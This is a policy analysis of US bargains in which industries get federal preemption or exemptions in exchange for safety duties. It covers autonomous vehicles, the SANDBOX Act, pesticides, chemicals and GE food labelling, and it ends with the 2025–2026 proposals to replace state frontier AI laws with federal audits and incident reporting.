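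The House tried something similar in 2017 with the SELF DRIVE Act, which it passed by voice vote. The bill would have raised the cap on exempted vehicles to 25,000 in the first year and eventually to 100,000, required manufacturers to submit safety assessments, and stopped states from regulating the design of automated vehicles. A companion bill stalled in the Senate, where several Democrats thought the safety requirements were too weak and wanted to protect injured people's right to sue.

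A House subcommittee advanced a new SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. The bill would override state laws, allow cars without manual controls and require manufacturers to produce a safety case. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted against the draft but still expected the parties to reach a deal. A separate draft from the committee's Republican chairman would raise the exemption cap to 90,000, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*.

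An industry group representing Waymo and others backed the SELF DRIVE Act, which unions opposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Supporters argue that human error causes most crashes, so delaying safer automated cars leads to more deaths. On behalf of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Brooks (2026) objected to the bill's "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority".

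Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a clause that would stop a state from banning the sale of an automated vehicle "if the manufacturer develops a safety case". The clause makes this relief conditional on the company writing a document, but does not require a regulator to find it convincing. The telephone companies faced a much harder test, because the FCC could and did reject their applications.

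Automated lorries and buses may get a federal framework first. In May 2026 a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a $580 billion transport bill that includes one, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Most of that support was probably for the bill's road and bridge funding rather than the framework.

### What crash reports can and can't reveal

In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles or advanced driver-assistance systems. The agency used powers it already had and gave the companies nothing in return, but the order produced the kind of data that a bargain over exemptions would need.

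NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one, and they can leave out some minor crashes. A crash involving a car using driver assistance no longer has to be reported just because the car needed towing. In the same announcement, the Transportation Department widened an exemption programme to include American-made automated vehicles.

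The reports have been useful to researchers and regulators. Researchers at Waymo combined them with the company's own mileage and found that over about 7 million driverless miles, its cars had roughly 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have in the same places. Outsiders could not have calculated this from the reports alone, because the order does not require companies to publish how far their cars drive. Regulators have also punished incomplete reporting. In 2023 a car operated by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise's reports left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

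Crash data misses dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In 2025, schools in Austin recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, once while a pupil was crossing the road. Atlanta's schools recorded six more. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December to correct their software. But most of the incidents NHTSA has reviewed happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, and in November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

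The same month, California barred Waymo from its freeways. Three of the company's cars had separately driven into closed construction zones, and another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic. The state called this an "imminent hazard to public safety" (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the problem with closed lanes.

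In both cases the early warning came from local observers, and in the freeway case a state acted before the federal recall. It isn't clear that a state could still do this under the SELF DRIVE Act, because the clause Sidley quotes covers making and selling vehicles, while California restricted where they could drive. A court might have to decide. A bill that trades state powers for a safety case should at least specify whether a state can take a car off the road when the safety case turns out to be wrong.

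### Waivers for AI companies

The SANDBOX Act would allow temporary exemptions for AI across the federal government. A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a product under relaxed rules while a regulator watches. Britain's financial regulator popularised the idea when it opened one in 2016.

The *SANDBOX Act*, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would let almost any company that develops or uses AI apply to suspend or change nearly any federal regulation or guidance, including regulations that Congress had specifically told an agency to write. The company would have to be based in the United States or plan to set up a business there within about six months of the waiver agreement. It could not ask to waive a consumer's existing right to sue for damages.

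The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run the programme. It would send each application to the agency in charge of the rule, which would have 90 days, plus one 30-day extension, to decide whether the benefits outweighed the risks. If the agency missed the deadline, OSTP would presume that it had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to OSTP's director, who could overrule the agency.

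A waiver would last two years, with up to four renewals, for a maximum of ten years. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had changed materially or the company had broken its agreement and failed to fix the breach. The programme would end after 12 years.

The company would have to sign an agreement on how to reduce the risks, tell the government within 72 hours about any incident that harmed consumers, and submit regular reports. It would also have to tell the public that it was taking part, that the product might not work as intended, what risks the agency had identified, and how to complain. These duties are more demanding than those for spaceflight, because the company would have to report harm to the government as well as warn customers.

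Cruz said the waivers would give companies "room to breathe" (FedScoop, 2025) and that participants would have to mitigate risks to health and consumers. Some rules fit AI badly because agencies wrote them before it existed, and a waiver could show whether a product is safe without them. Critics feared that companies could win waivers through political donations, according to *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*. The director's power to overrule expert agencies makes that worry more serious, though companies and opponents could challenge some of the decisions in court.

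The bill also favours repeal. Each year the director would tell Congress which rules should be repealed because companies had operated safely without them, and Congress could vote on a repeal under a fast procedure that limits House debate to two hours. The director would have to explain why every rule that an agency had waived, or had refused to waive, should be changed or repealed. The bill has no matching procedure for strengthening a rule if a trial goes badly.

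By May 2026, the bill had not moved since its introduction, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2750*. Even if it passed, it would not help much with a bargain over frontier AI, because few federal regulations restrict the training of frontier models and developers would have little to seek waivers from. Companies selling AI in heavily regulated areas, such as medicine and finance, would benefit most.

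### Who gains if Congress does nothing

The space companies repeatedly asked Congress for more relief and got what they wanted each time, even though they needed a new law and their opponents only needed Congress to do nothing. This counts against a common defense of putting a sunset on relief, which is that industry will have to come back and ask for more.

One reason is that seven of the eight extensions were in bills Congress wanted for other purposes, such as funding the government or running the aviation system. A member who wanted passengers protected would have had to vote against the whole bill or get the extension removed. Few passengers had flown, and nobody had organised them.

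The other reason is that the expiry date would have given passengers little protection. It lets the FAA start proposing rules, but companies can carry on as before until the agency finishes, so inaction still favours the industry. The period ran out for five days in May 2024 because Congress was late to extend it, and no company had to change anything.

Congress could have made the deadline matter by writing a fallback into the original law. For example, if the FAA's existing recommended practices for human spaceflight safety became compulsory on the end date unless the agency had issued something better, companies would have a reason to help it write a good rule on time. They would probably fight over the fallback from the start, because it might suit some vehicles badly, but they would do so before they had the exemption.

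Congress could also have measured experience in flights instead of years. An exemption limited to 50 flights would have expired by May 2025, and companies could not have asked for more time on the grounds that they had hardly flown.

A vehicle exemption has a better default, because when it expires the manufacturer can no longer sell cars that break the standard and must give NHTSA a reason to renew the exemption. The SANDBOX Act would also restore the old rule eventually, but for up to ten years an agency's silence and the near-automatic renewals would both favor the company. By then the company might have millions of customers who would be angry to lose the product.

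When a safety duty expires rather than the regulatory relief, the industry benefits immediately if Congress does nothing, as happened with the rule that kept the Bells' long-distance business separate. A lapse in the five-year drug fees would hurt both sides. If Congress let the three-year limit in the June 2026 House AI draft expire, it would work better than the spaceflight limit, because existing state laws could apply again without an agency having to write new rules.

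## One national rule in place of state rules for pesticides, chemicals and food labels

Companies that sell across the country will often accept a federal duty if it spares them from following different rules in different states. Congress offered them that trade for pesticide residues in 1996, and for industrial chemicals and genetically engineered food in 2016. All three laws passed comfortably and are still in force. The EPA did most of what the pesticide law required within ten years, but it has missed most of its deadlines under the chemicals law. Shoppers waited more than five years for the label on genetically engineered food.

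### Why food companies wanted a deal

Until 1996, the EPA applied two standards to pesticide residues. For raw food, it could weigh the risk against the benefit to farmers. For processed food, it had to follow the Delaney clause, a 1958 rule that banned any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. A residue in processed food was exempt if it stayed within the limit for the raw crop, so the clause affected only cancer-causing pesticides that became more concentrated in processing, as when factories turned tomatoes into paste.

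In 1988 the EPA decided to overlook negligible cancer risks in processed food, but a federal appeals court ruled in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) that the Delaney clause allowed no such exception. According to the Cato Institute, the EPA then agreed in a settlement to phase out some fungicides, starting in 1996. Food processors depended on those fungicides. Earlier attempts to get Congress to change the clause had failed, so this time the processors expected to have to give something up in return.

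Environmental groups also had a reason to trade. EWG's *The Nation's New Pesticide Law* estimates that the Delaney clause covered perhaps 80 of 8,000 food uses of pesticides. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences reported that the limits on pesticides in food did too little to protect children, who eat more for their size than adults do.

The House Committee on Commerce sent the Food Quality Protection Act to the full House on 23 July 1996. The House passed it that day by 417 votes to 0, and the Senate approved it the next day without a recorded vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* notes that the act removed only pesticide residues from the Delaney clause, which still applied to other food additives.

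In the earlier three-bloc example, the safety bloc had to worry about what would happen without a deal. Here industry had to worry, because the court's ruling meant it would lose the fungicides if Congress did nothing.

### Ten years to review 9,721 limits

The act set one standard for all food, "a reasonable certainty of no harm", according to the EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*. The EPA had to count exposure from drinking water and household use as well as food, and to consider the combined effects of pesticides that harm the body in the same way. It also had to recheck all 9,721 existing limits within ten years, starting with the riskiest pesticides and meeting interim targets after three and six years.

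The EPA reports that it finished within the ten years and revoked or changed almost 4,000 limits, about two in five. This number overstates the effect on people's diets, because many of the revoked limits were for uses that manufacturers had already given up. The EPA's record is still good for an agency with a statutory deadline.

The EPA had some advantages in reviewing old pesticides. A 1988 law had already made manufacturers submit new safety studies on them, and manufacturers paid annual fees that helped fund the reviews. In 1999 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued over slow progress, and a 2001 settlement set dates for some of the most toxic pesticides. The EPA could also keep a limit only if it found the limit safe, so missing evidence could count against the pesticide.

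States lost the power to set stricter residue limits, but only where the EPA had found that its limit met the new standard. If the EPA never rechecked a limit, a state could keep a stricter one. States could also still require warnings on food or ban the use of a pesticide.

### The margin for children and the chlorpyrifos dispute

To set a safe dose, the EPA usually takes the highest dose that did no harm in animal tests and divides it by 100, to allow for differences between animals and people and among people. The 1996 act required the EPA to divide by a further 10 to protect infants and children, unless reliable data showed that a different margin would be safe. If the highest harmless dose in animals is 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, the safe dose for people would normally be 0.01 milligrams, and the extra margin cuts it to 0.001. If the EPA uses an extra factor of 3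 instead of 10, the safe dose is about 0.0033 milligrams, more than three times as high.

People soon disagreed about how often the EPA should use that exception. Watnick (1999), in *Risk Assessment*, accused the agency of hiding policy choices inside technical assessments and dismantling the safeguards for children. Pesticide makers, by contrast, complained that the EPA relied on pessimistic assumptions instead of waiting for data. In 2008 a federal appeals court accepted the agency's use of computer models to estimate residues in drinking water, but sent back some decisions because the agency hadn't explained why it chose a smaller safety factor.

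The longest fight was over chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that some studies link to harm to children's developing brains. The EPA and the manufacturers agreed to end most household uses in 2000, but farmers could still spray it on crops. In 2007, two environmental groups petitioned the EPA to revoke all its limits on chlorpyrifos residue in food. The EPA proposed to do so in 2015, then refused in 2017 under a new administration. In 2021, an appeals court ordered it to revoke the limits or change them to levels it could show were safe, and it revoked them all. Another appeals court overturned that decision in 2023 because the EPA had not properly considered keeping the limits for some crops. In December 2024, the agency proposed to keep limits for 11 crops and revoke the rest.

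By then several states had acted against chlorpyrifos on their own. Hawaii passed a ban in 2018, and California ended almost all use in 2020. The 1996 act had taken away the states' power over residue limits, but they could still stop farmers from using a pesticide.

### When a federal review pauses state chemical rules

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 let the EPA restrict industrial chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk". In 40 years the agency limited or banned only five of the chemicals already on sale, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General (2020). A federal appeals court threw out the EPA's asbestos ban in 1991 because the agency had not properly considered milder measures, and later attempts to restrict chemicals mostly failed too, according to the law firm Wiley's *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*. States began to write their own restrictions.

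By 2016, companies wanted a predictable federal system, unions wanted safer workplaces, and campaigners wanted more openness, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026). The House passed the reform, the Lautenberg Act, by 403 votes to 12, and the Senate passed it by voice vote. Once the EPA starts evaluating a chemical, it has three years to finish, or three and a half with an extension. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it normally has two more years to issue a final rule.

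Federal law displaces state restrictions in two steps, starting with a temporary pause. Once the EPA publishes the scope of its evaluation of a chemical, which lists the uses and hazards it will study, states can't adopt new restrictions on that chemical. The pause ends when the EPA publishes the evaluation or misses the deadline for it. The scope is due six months into the evaluation, so the pause should last no more than about three years.

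Permanent preemption begins only when the EPA decides that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk or issues a final rule to control the risk. Even then, it covers only the uses and risks the agency studied. States can keep enforcing restrictions they adopted before 22 April 2016, and they can still act under some older laws, such as California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer. They can also ask the EPA for waivers. The temporary pause did not apply to the first ten chemicals the agency evaluated.

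Under this design, a slow review hurts industry as well as the public. The EPA began evaluating 20 more chemicals in December 2019, so any pause on state rules for them had ended by June 2023. It finished the first of those evaluations in September 2024 and had finished ten by mid-2026. By then, states had been free to pass new restrictions on the other ten for three years.

### What the EPA had finished by 2026

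The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). The EPA had published the scopes for the first ten chemicals on time but was two to seven months late with nine of the ten evaluations. It had proposed a rule for only one chemical, asbestos, and did so four months late.

New chemicals were also delayed. Before 2016, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA unless the agency intervened. The reform made the company wait for a decision, and GAO found that the EPA typically made one within the 90 days less than 10 per cent of the time.

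EPA officials mainly blamed a lack of money and staff. The reform required the agency to make a formal decision on every new chemical, where before it had done so for about a fifth, yet its funding stayed roughly level for six years. The law let it charge companies up to a quarter of the programme's cost, but its first fees brought in only about 13 per cent of the estimated cost, and the EPA later called that estimate "artificially low". GAO agreed that resources mattered but also faulted the EPA for having no long-term plan to recruit and keep the staff it needed.

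The EPA also revised its first evaluations, which had generally assumed that workers always wore protective equipment and had judged each use of a chemical separately. In 2021, under a new administration, it dropped the equipment assumption and began making a single judgement about each chemical as a whole. Officials told GAO that the original approach would have protected people less and exposed the agency to lawsuits, but revising the evaluations delayed the rules.

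The agency finally issued rules for five of the ten chemicals in 2024. Most of the table's other details come from the *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) by Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that follows the programme.

| Chemical | Rule to control the risk |
|---|---|
| Methylene chloride | Final in 2024; a court threw it out in September 2026 |
| Chrysotile asbestos | Final in 2024; under challenge in court |
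| Trichloroethylene | Final in 2024; the EPA has postponed the terms for exempted uses |
| Perchloroethylene; carbon tetrachloride | Final in 2024; the EPA plans to amend both |
| 1-Bromopropane; N-methylpyrrolidone; Pigment Violet 29 | Proposed, but final rules still overdue in July 2026 |
| HBCD; 1,4-dioxane | Not yet proposed in July 2026 |

Methylene chloride is a solvent used in paint stripper, and its fumes have killed workers. The EPA's 2024 rule banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and strictly limited exposure in the rest, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones 2026). The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that had rejected the asbestos ban in 1991, ruled against the EPA, faulting it for judging the chemical as a whole and for assuming, without enough evidence, that workers wore no protective equipment. The EPA had adopted both practices partly to avoid losing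 in court.

*The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) notes that TSCA requires "substantial evidence" for the agency's decisions, a stricter test than most agencies face. Congress kept this requirement in 2016 when it removed some of the old law's other obstacles. The ruling presumably also freed states to restrict the solvent again, because permanent preemption depends on a final rule.

### Another set of expiring fees

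The EPA's power to charge these fees was due to expire in September 2026, which gave industry a chance to seek changes to the law. House and Senate committees each drafted a bill. The Senate draft would have extended the fees by 20 years and focused on how new chemicals are approved, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law.

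The Senate draft's focus on new chemicals makes sense, because a slow decision stops a company from selling a new chemical but not an old one. However, slow reviews of old chemicals also leave states free to regulate them. Wiley's *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026) criticised the Senate draft for neglecting the growing number of state restrictions.

With elections approaching, Congress postponed the amendments and extended the fees only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). In *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make larger changes.

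The EPA can change the programme without Congress. In September 2025 it proposed going back to judging each use of a chemical separately, which would also be consistent with the Fifth Circuit's view.

### The food label that arrived five years late

Vermont passed the first law requiring labels on genetically engineered food that didn't depend on other states acting first. Its rule took effect on 1 July 2016, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for each mislabelled product in each store, according to JD Supra. Food companies didn't want to make special packaging for one small state, and some had already started labelling nationwide.

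The industry first sought relief from state labelling laws without accepting compulsory disclosure in return. In 2015 the House passed a bill that would have overridden the state laws and made federal labelling voluntary. A similar bill fell about a dozen votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate in March 2016. Once negotiators added compulsory disclosure, the Senate passed the package by 63 votes to 30 and the House by 306 to 117. This sequence is unusually good evidence of a real bargain, because the Senate had just blocked the industry's half on its own.

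President Obama signed the law on 29 July. Vermont's attorney general stopped enforcing the state's rule on 2 August, about a month after it took effect, according to the Office of the Vermont Attorney General's *GE Food Labeling Rule* (2020). Congress gave the Department of Agriculture two years to write the federal rule.

| Date | What happened | Days after signing |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2016 | Federal law displaces state labelling rules | 0 |
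| 29 July 2018 | Federal rule due | 730 |
| 21 December 2018 | Department publishes the rule | 875 |
| 1 January 2020 | Large companies can begin to follow it voluntarily | 1,251 |
| 1 January 2022 | Labels become compulsory | 1,982 |

The timing gap was therefore 1,982 days, or about five years and five months. Congress allowed the department 730 days to write the rule. The department was 145 days late, which accounts for only 7 per cent of the gap, and it then gave companies another 1,107 days to comply. If it had met its deadline and allowed the same time for compliance, the gap would still have been just over five years.

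In the earlier ten-year example, the safety bloc gained 3 from a duty that was certain and started on time. A delay this long would cut that gain to about 0.3.

Congress could have avoided the gap between Vermont's rule and compulsory federal labels. The law overrides state rules in two provisions (Harrison and Jackson 2017). One bars state labelling rules that differ from the federal standard, and could arguably have left Vermont's rule alone until that standard existed. The other bars state rules on labelling genetically engineered food without mentioning the standard, so it took effect immediately. If Congress had left out the second provision and tied the first to the date when federal labels became compulsory, Vermont could have kept its rule until 2022. Companies would have objected to having to redesign their packaging twice.

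Congress had handled this better in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, which created the standard nutrition panel on American food. Most of the act's preemption of state nutrition labels took effect only when the federal rules did. If the FDA missed its deadline, its proposed rules would automatically become final. The FDA was slightly late, publishing the final rules in January 1993, just over two years after the act. Companies had to use the new panel by May 1994.

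The federal labeling rule for genetically engineered food was also weaker than Vermont's in some ways. The Department of Agriculture can audit companies' records, hold hearings and publish the results, but it can't fine anyone for a missing label, according to Seyfarth. Manufacturers with less than $2.5 million in annual sales are exempt. The rule also left out highly refined ingredients, such as sugar and oil, if they contained no detectable modified genetic material. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that the department was wrong to exclude them.

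On the other hand, the federal label covers the whole country, which has about 500 times as many people as Vermont. The delay probably did little harm to health, because in 2016 the National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that approved genetically engineered crops were less safe to eat than other crops. An equally long delay would matter much more for a requirement that prevented injuries.

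### Why the pesticide law worked better

| | Pesticides (1996) | Chemicals (2016) | Food labels (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states lost | Stricter residue limits | New rules during a federal review; most rules on the same uses after a federal decision | Their own labelling rules for engineered food |
| When they lost it | Once the EPA found its own limit safe | When the EPA published a scope, then when it decided | Immediately |
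| What they kept | Warnings and bans on use | Many older laws; waivers | No separate labelling standard |
| The federal duty | Recheck 9,721 limits in ten years | Evaluate chemicals and control the risks | Write and apply a national label |
| Result | Finished in ten years, by the EPA's account | Most deadlines missed | Compulsory after five years and five months |

All three laws set deadlines, so deadlines alone can't explain the difference. The pesticide law's interim targets probably helped, because people could see by 1999 whether the EPA was on schedule. But the chemicals law has more detailed deadlines, and the EPA missed most of them.

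Money explains the difference between the pesticide and chemicals programmes better than the EPA's general competence does, since the agency ran both. The pesticide programme could draw on fees and years of company studies, while the chemicals programme took on far more work with roughly the same budget. The burden of proof may have mattered as much. To keep a pesticide limit, the EPA had to find the limit safe, but to restrict a chemical it has to show that the chemical is dangerous and then defend the evidence in court. Extra staff would help the agency do this but wouldn't change the burden of proof.

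Courts can make an agency work faster. In one case, the EPA agreed to complete a second asbestos evaluation by 1 December 2024 and did so within days of that date. It is now under a court-approved agreement to finish eleven chemical evaluations in 2026, though by midsummer it had finished only one. But courts can't provide the staff to meet a deadline, and an agency that rushes may produce a weaker decision that another court overturns. In litigation over chlorpyrifos and methylene chloride, courts overturned the EPA's restrictions as well as its inaction.

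State powers offer some protection when the federal government fails to act. California and Hawaii didn't have to wait for the EPA to settle the chlorpyrifos dispute, and a state can restrict a chemical once the EPA misses its deadline for evaluating it. Industry therefore gets less uniformity than it bargained for, and only people in the states that act are protected. But the prospect of state restrictions after a missed deadline also gives companies a reason to want the EPA to finish on time. Food companies had no such reason, because Vermont would not have got its labeling rule back even if the federal label was late.

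## Proposals to trade state AI laws for federal safety duties, 2025 to 2026

Supporters of overriding state AI laws tried twice in 2025 to block state regulation, offering no federal safety rules in return, and failed both times. By the summer of 2026, they were offering audits, incident reports and a federal power to suspend a dangerous model. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Food companies had gone through much the same sequence a decade earlier. They first asked Congress to override state labelling laws without a compulsory federal label, and accepted one only after the Senate blocked that proposal.

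### A moratorium with no federal duty

The House passed its moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but let them keep laws that made AI easier to use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Supporters chose a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate rules keep provisions with no real effect on spending or revenue out of such bills, so Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, turned the moratorium into a condition on federal money. States that wanted part of a new $500 million broadband fund would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws.

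Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected. Her state had recently passed a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and voices. But the exemption covered only laws that did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so companies could still have challenged the laws Blackburn wanted to save. She withdrew her support the next day, arguing that Congress should pass its own protections for children and privacy before blocking state laws.

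On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters joined the majority once they knew they had lost. The compromise reduced how much state law Blackburn would lose but gave her no federal protection to replace it, a weakness that later offers tried to fix.

### The state laws that followed

The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing the frontier safety laws they soon passed. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The laws share most of their definitions, and all three require large developers to publish a frontier safety framework. Most of the differences below come from the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison.

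| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Regular filings on the company's ownership | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine for a violation | $1 million | $3 million if repeated | $3 million if repeated |

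A company that reported incidents within 72 hours and paid for a yearly audit would therefore meet most of the three states' requirements. In California, the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the deadline drops to 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

The state laws are weaker at ensuring the quality of compliance. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) gives the example of xAI, whose published framework complies with SB 53 but describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois requires competent auditors but gives no agency explicit power to write rules on what a competent audit involves. New York's financial regulator can write some rules. A federal agency with broad power to set minimum standards could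 therefore improve compliance even if the federal duties were the same on paper as the states'.

### Pressure on the states without a new law

In November 2025 Republicans in Congress were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump supported them, saying the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House leaders hoped to put the language in the annual defence bill, but the final text did not include it.

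Trump signed an executive order instead that December. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the order relied on pressure. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some of their federal broadband money. The order imposed no safety duty on AI companies.

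It also directed officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would leave some state laws in place, including those on child safety. The White House published its recommendations in March 2026. It asked Congress to protect children, limit unauthorised AI copies of people's voices and likenesses, and stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, and it opposed creating a new federal AI regulator.

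Blackburn released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, at about the same time. It would have had the federal government evaluate advanced systems that passed certain thresholds of capability, scale or risk. Even Republicans who wanted one national law disagreed about what it should contain, including on copyright. Under Blackburn's draft, training AI on copyrighted work would not be fair use, while the White House believed such training was legal and wanted to leave the question to the courts, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*.

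### How Mythos helped to produce a bipartisan draft

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a preemption bill. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had long wanted more oversight of AI.

According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that she was motivated by Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Mythos, a model that was much better at carrying out cyberattacks than earlier models. Administration officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI also began to talk about balancing innovation with safety. They even considered requiring a licence before release, as the FDA does for drugs. OpenAI had publicly called for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the idea had since lost support in Washington.

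On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that an AI law would last only if both parties wrote it. Obernolte had conceded real federal duties, and Trahan had conceded broad preemption.

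### What the June draft would have taken from states

For three years, no state could have passed or enforced a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States would have kept laws that apply to everyone, such as those on civil rights and privacy, and could still have regulated what happens after a company releases a model. People could still have brought ordinary lawsuits over defective products.

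The *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws by replacing their duties with similar federal ones. But the same document lists two other California laws that the draft would have weakened overall.

One of them, AB 2013, requires developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data. Under the draft, only frontier developers would have had to publish anything, and their required disclosures did not include training data. The other, SB 942, requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems create. The draft would have displaced part of that law and asked the government to develop voluntary standards instead. This went beyond one-to-one preemption, and it was unclear how much further a court would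 have extended the preemption.

### What it would have required of developers

The draft used California's computing threshold for frontier models and its $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. Unlike California's law, it excluded developers with revenue of $50 million or less in the previous year.

All frontier developers would have had to publish a report with each new model, describing the model's intended uses and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments. They would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over it. If someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers would have had to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

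Large developers would also have had to publish and follow a frontier safety framework that covered models used only internally, including the risk that a model would get around its oversight. They would have had to pay an independent verification organisation to check twice a year whether they were complying and whether their precautions were good enough.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would have licensed the verifiers. The draft would have required each verifier to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain in advance how it would test a developer's precautions. Developers would have had to give verifiers access to unredacted records, staff and systems. A verifier that learned something that made an earlier favourable finding wrong would have had seven days to tell CAISI. The draft protected verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, but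 CAISI would have had to revoke a verifier's licence if a model that verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate protections.

Under the draft, protection was adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. It would pass, because the expected damage would be $10 billion. The test would not require the company to spend another $100 million on security, even if that would halve the risk and so prevent $5 billion of expected damage.

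The draft also left unclear what would happen if a model failed. It set a penalty for refusing to hire a verifier, withholding records or misleading CAISI, but none specifically for ignoring a verifier's advice. Bullock noticed this, and Trahan's office signalled that it might close the gap. Bullock also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers. The draft would have protected employees who reported a violation of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that was legal.

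### Penalties, money and state enforcement

A developer could have faced a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and each day of a violation would have counted separately. A violation that lasted a year could have cost up to $365 million, nearly three-quarters of the annual revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold. The same penalty would have been a much smaller share of the largest developers' revenue.

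State attorneys general could have chosen to receive the companies' incident reports and the verifiers' findings, and could have sued for the same penalties. If the federal attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have had to wait. States would have lost the power to write their own rules but kept some power to enforce the federal ones, which would have given the duty some protection if a federal administration chose not to enforce it.

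CAISI's authorised budget would have been $100 million a year for three years, compared with the $15 million it was receiving. Congress could still have provided less in a later spending bill, because an authorisation only permits spending. But CAISI could also have charged fees to verifiers and large developers and spent the money without further approval. The EPA's chemicals programme had struggled partly because its budget stayed flat while its duties grew, so an independent source of money would have been useful.

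### Three years in which to do everything

Most of the deadlines in the draft ran from the day it became law.

| Months after enactment | What the draft called for |
|---|---|
| 0 | States stop enforcing laws on model development |
| 2 | The Commerce Department re-establishes CAISI under the new law |
| 5 | Last date to appoint CAISI's director |
| 6 | CAISI opens a channel for incident reports |
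| 12 | Large developers publish frameworks and hire verifiers |
| 36 | Preemption, the developers' duties and CAISI's new powers all expire |

Preemption would have lasted three years, and the frameworks and audits would have lasted two at most. After the deadline for appointing its director, CAISI would have had about seven months to write the licensing rules and approve verifiers in time for developers to hire one. If it had finished 508 days late, the average overrun for significant agency actions in Gersen and O'Connell's data, the first audits would have started about 29 months into the three years, about seven months before the law expired.

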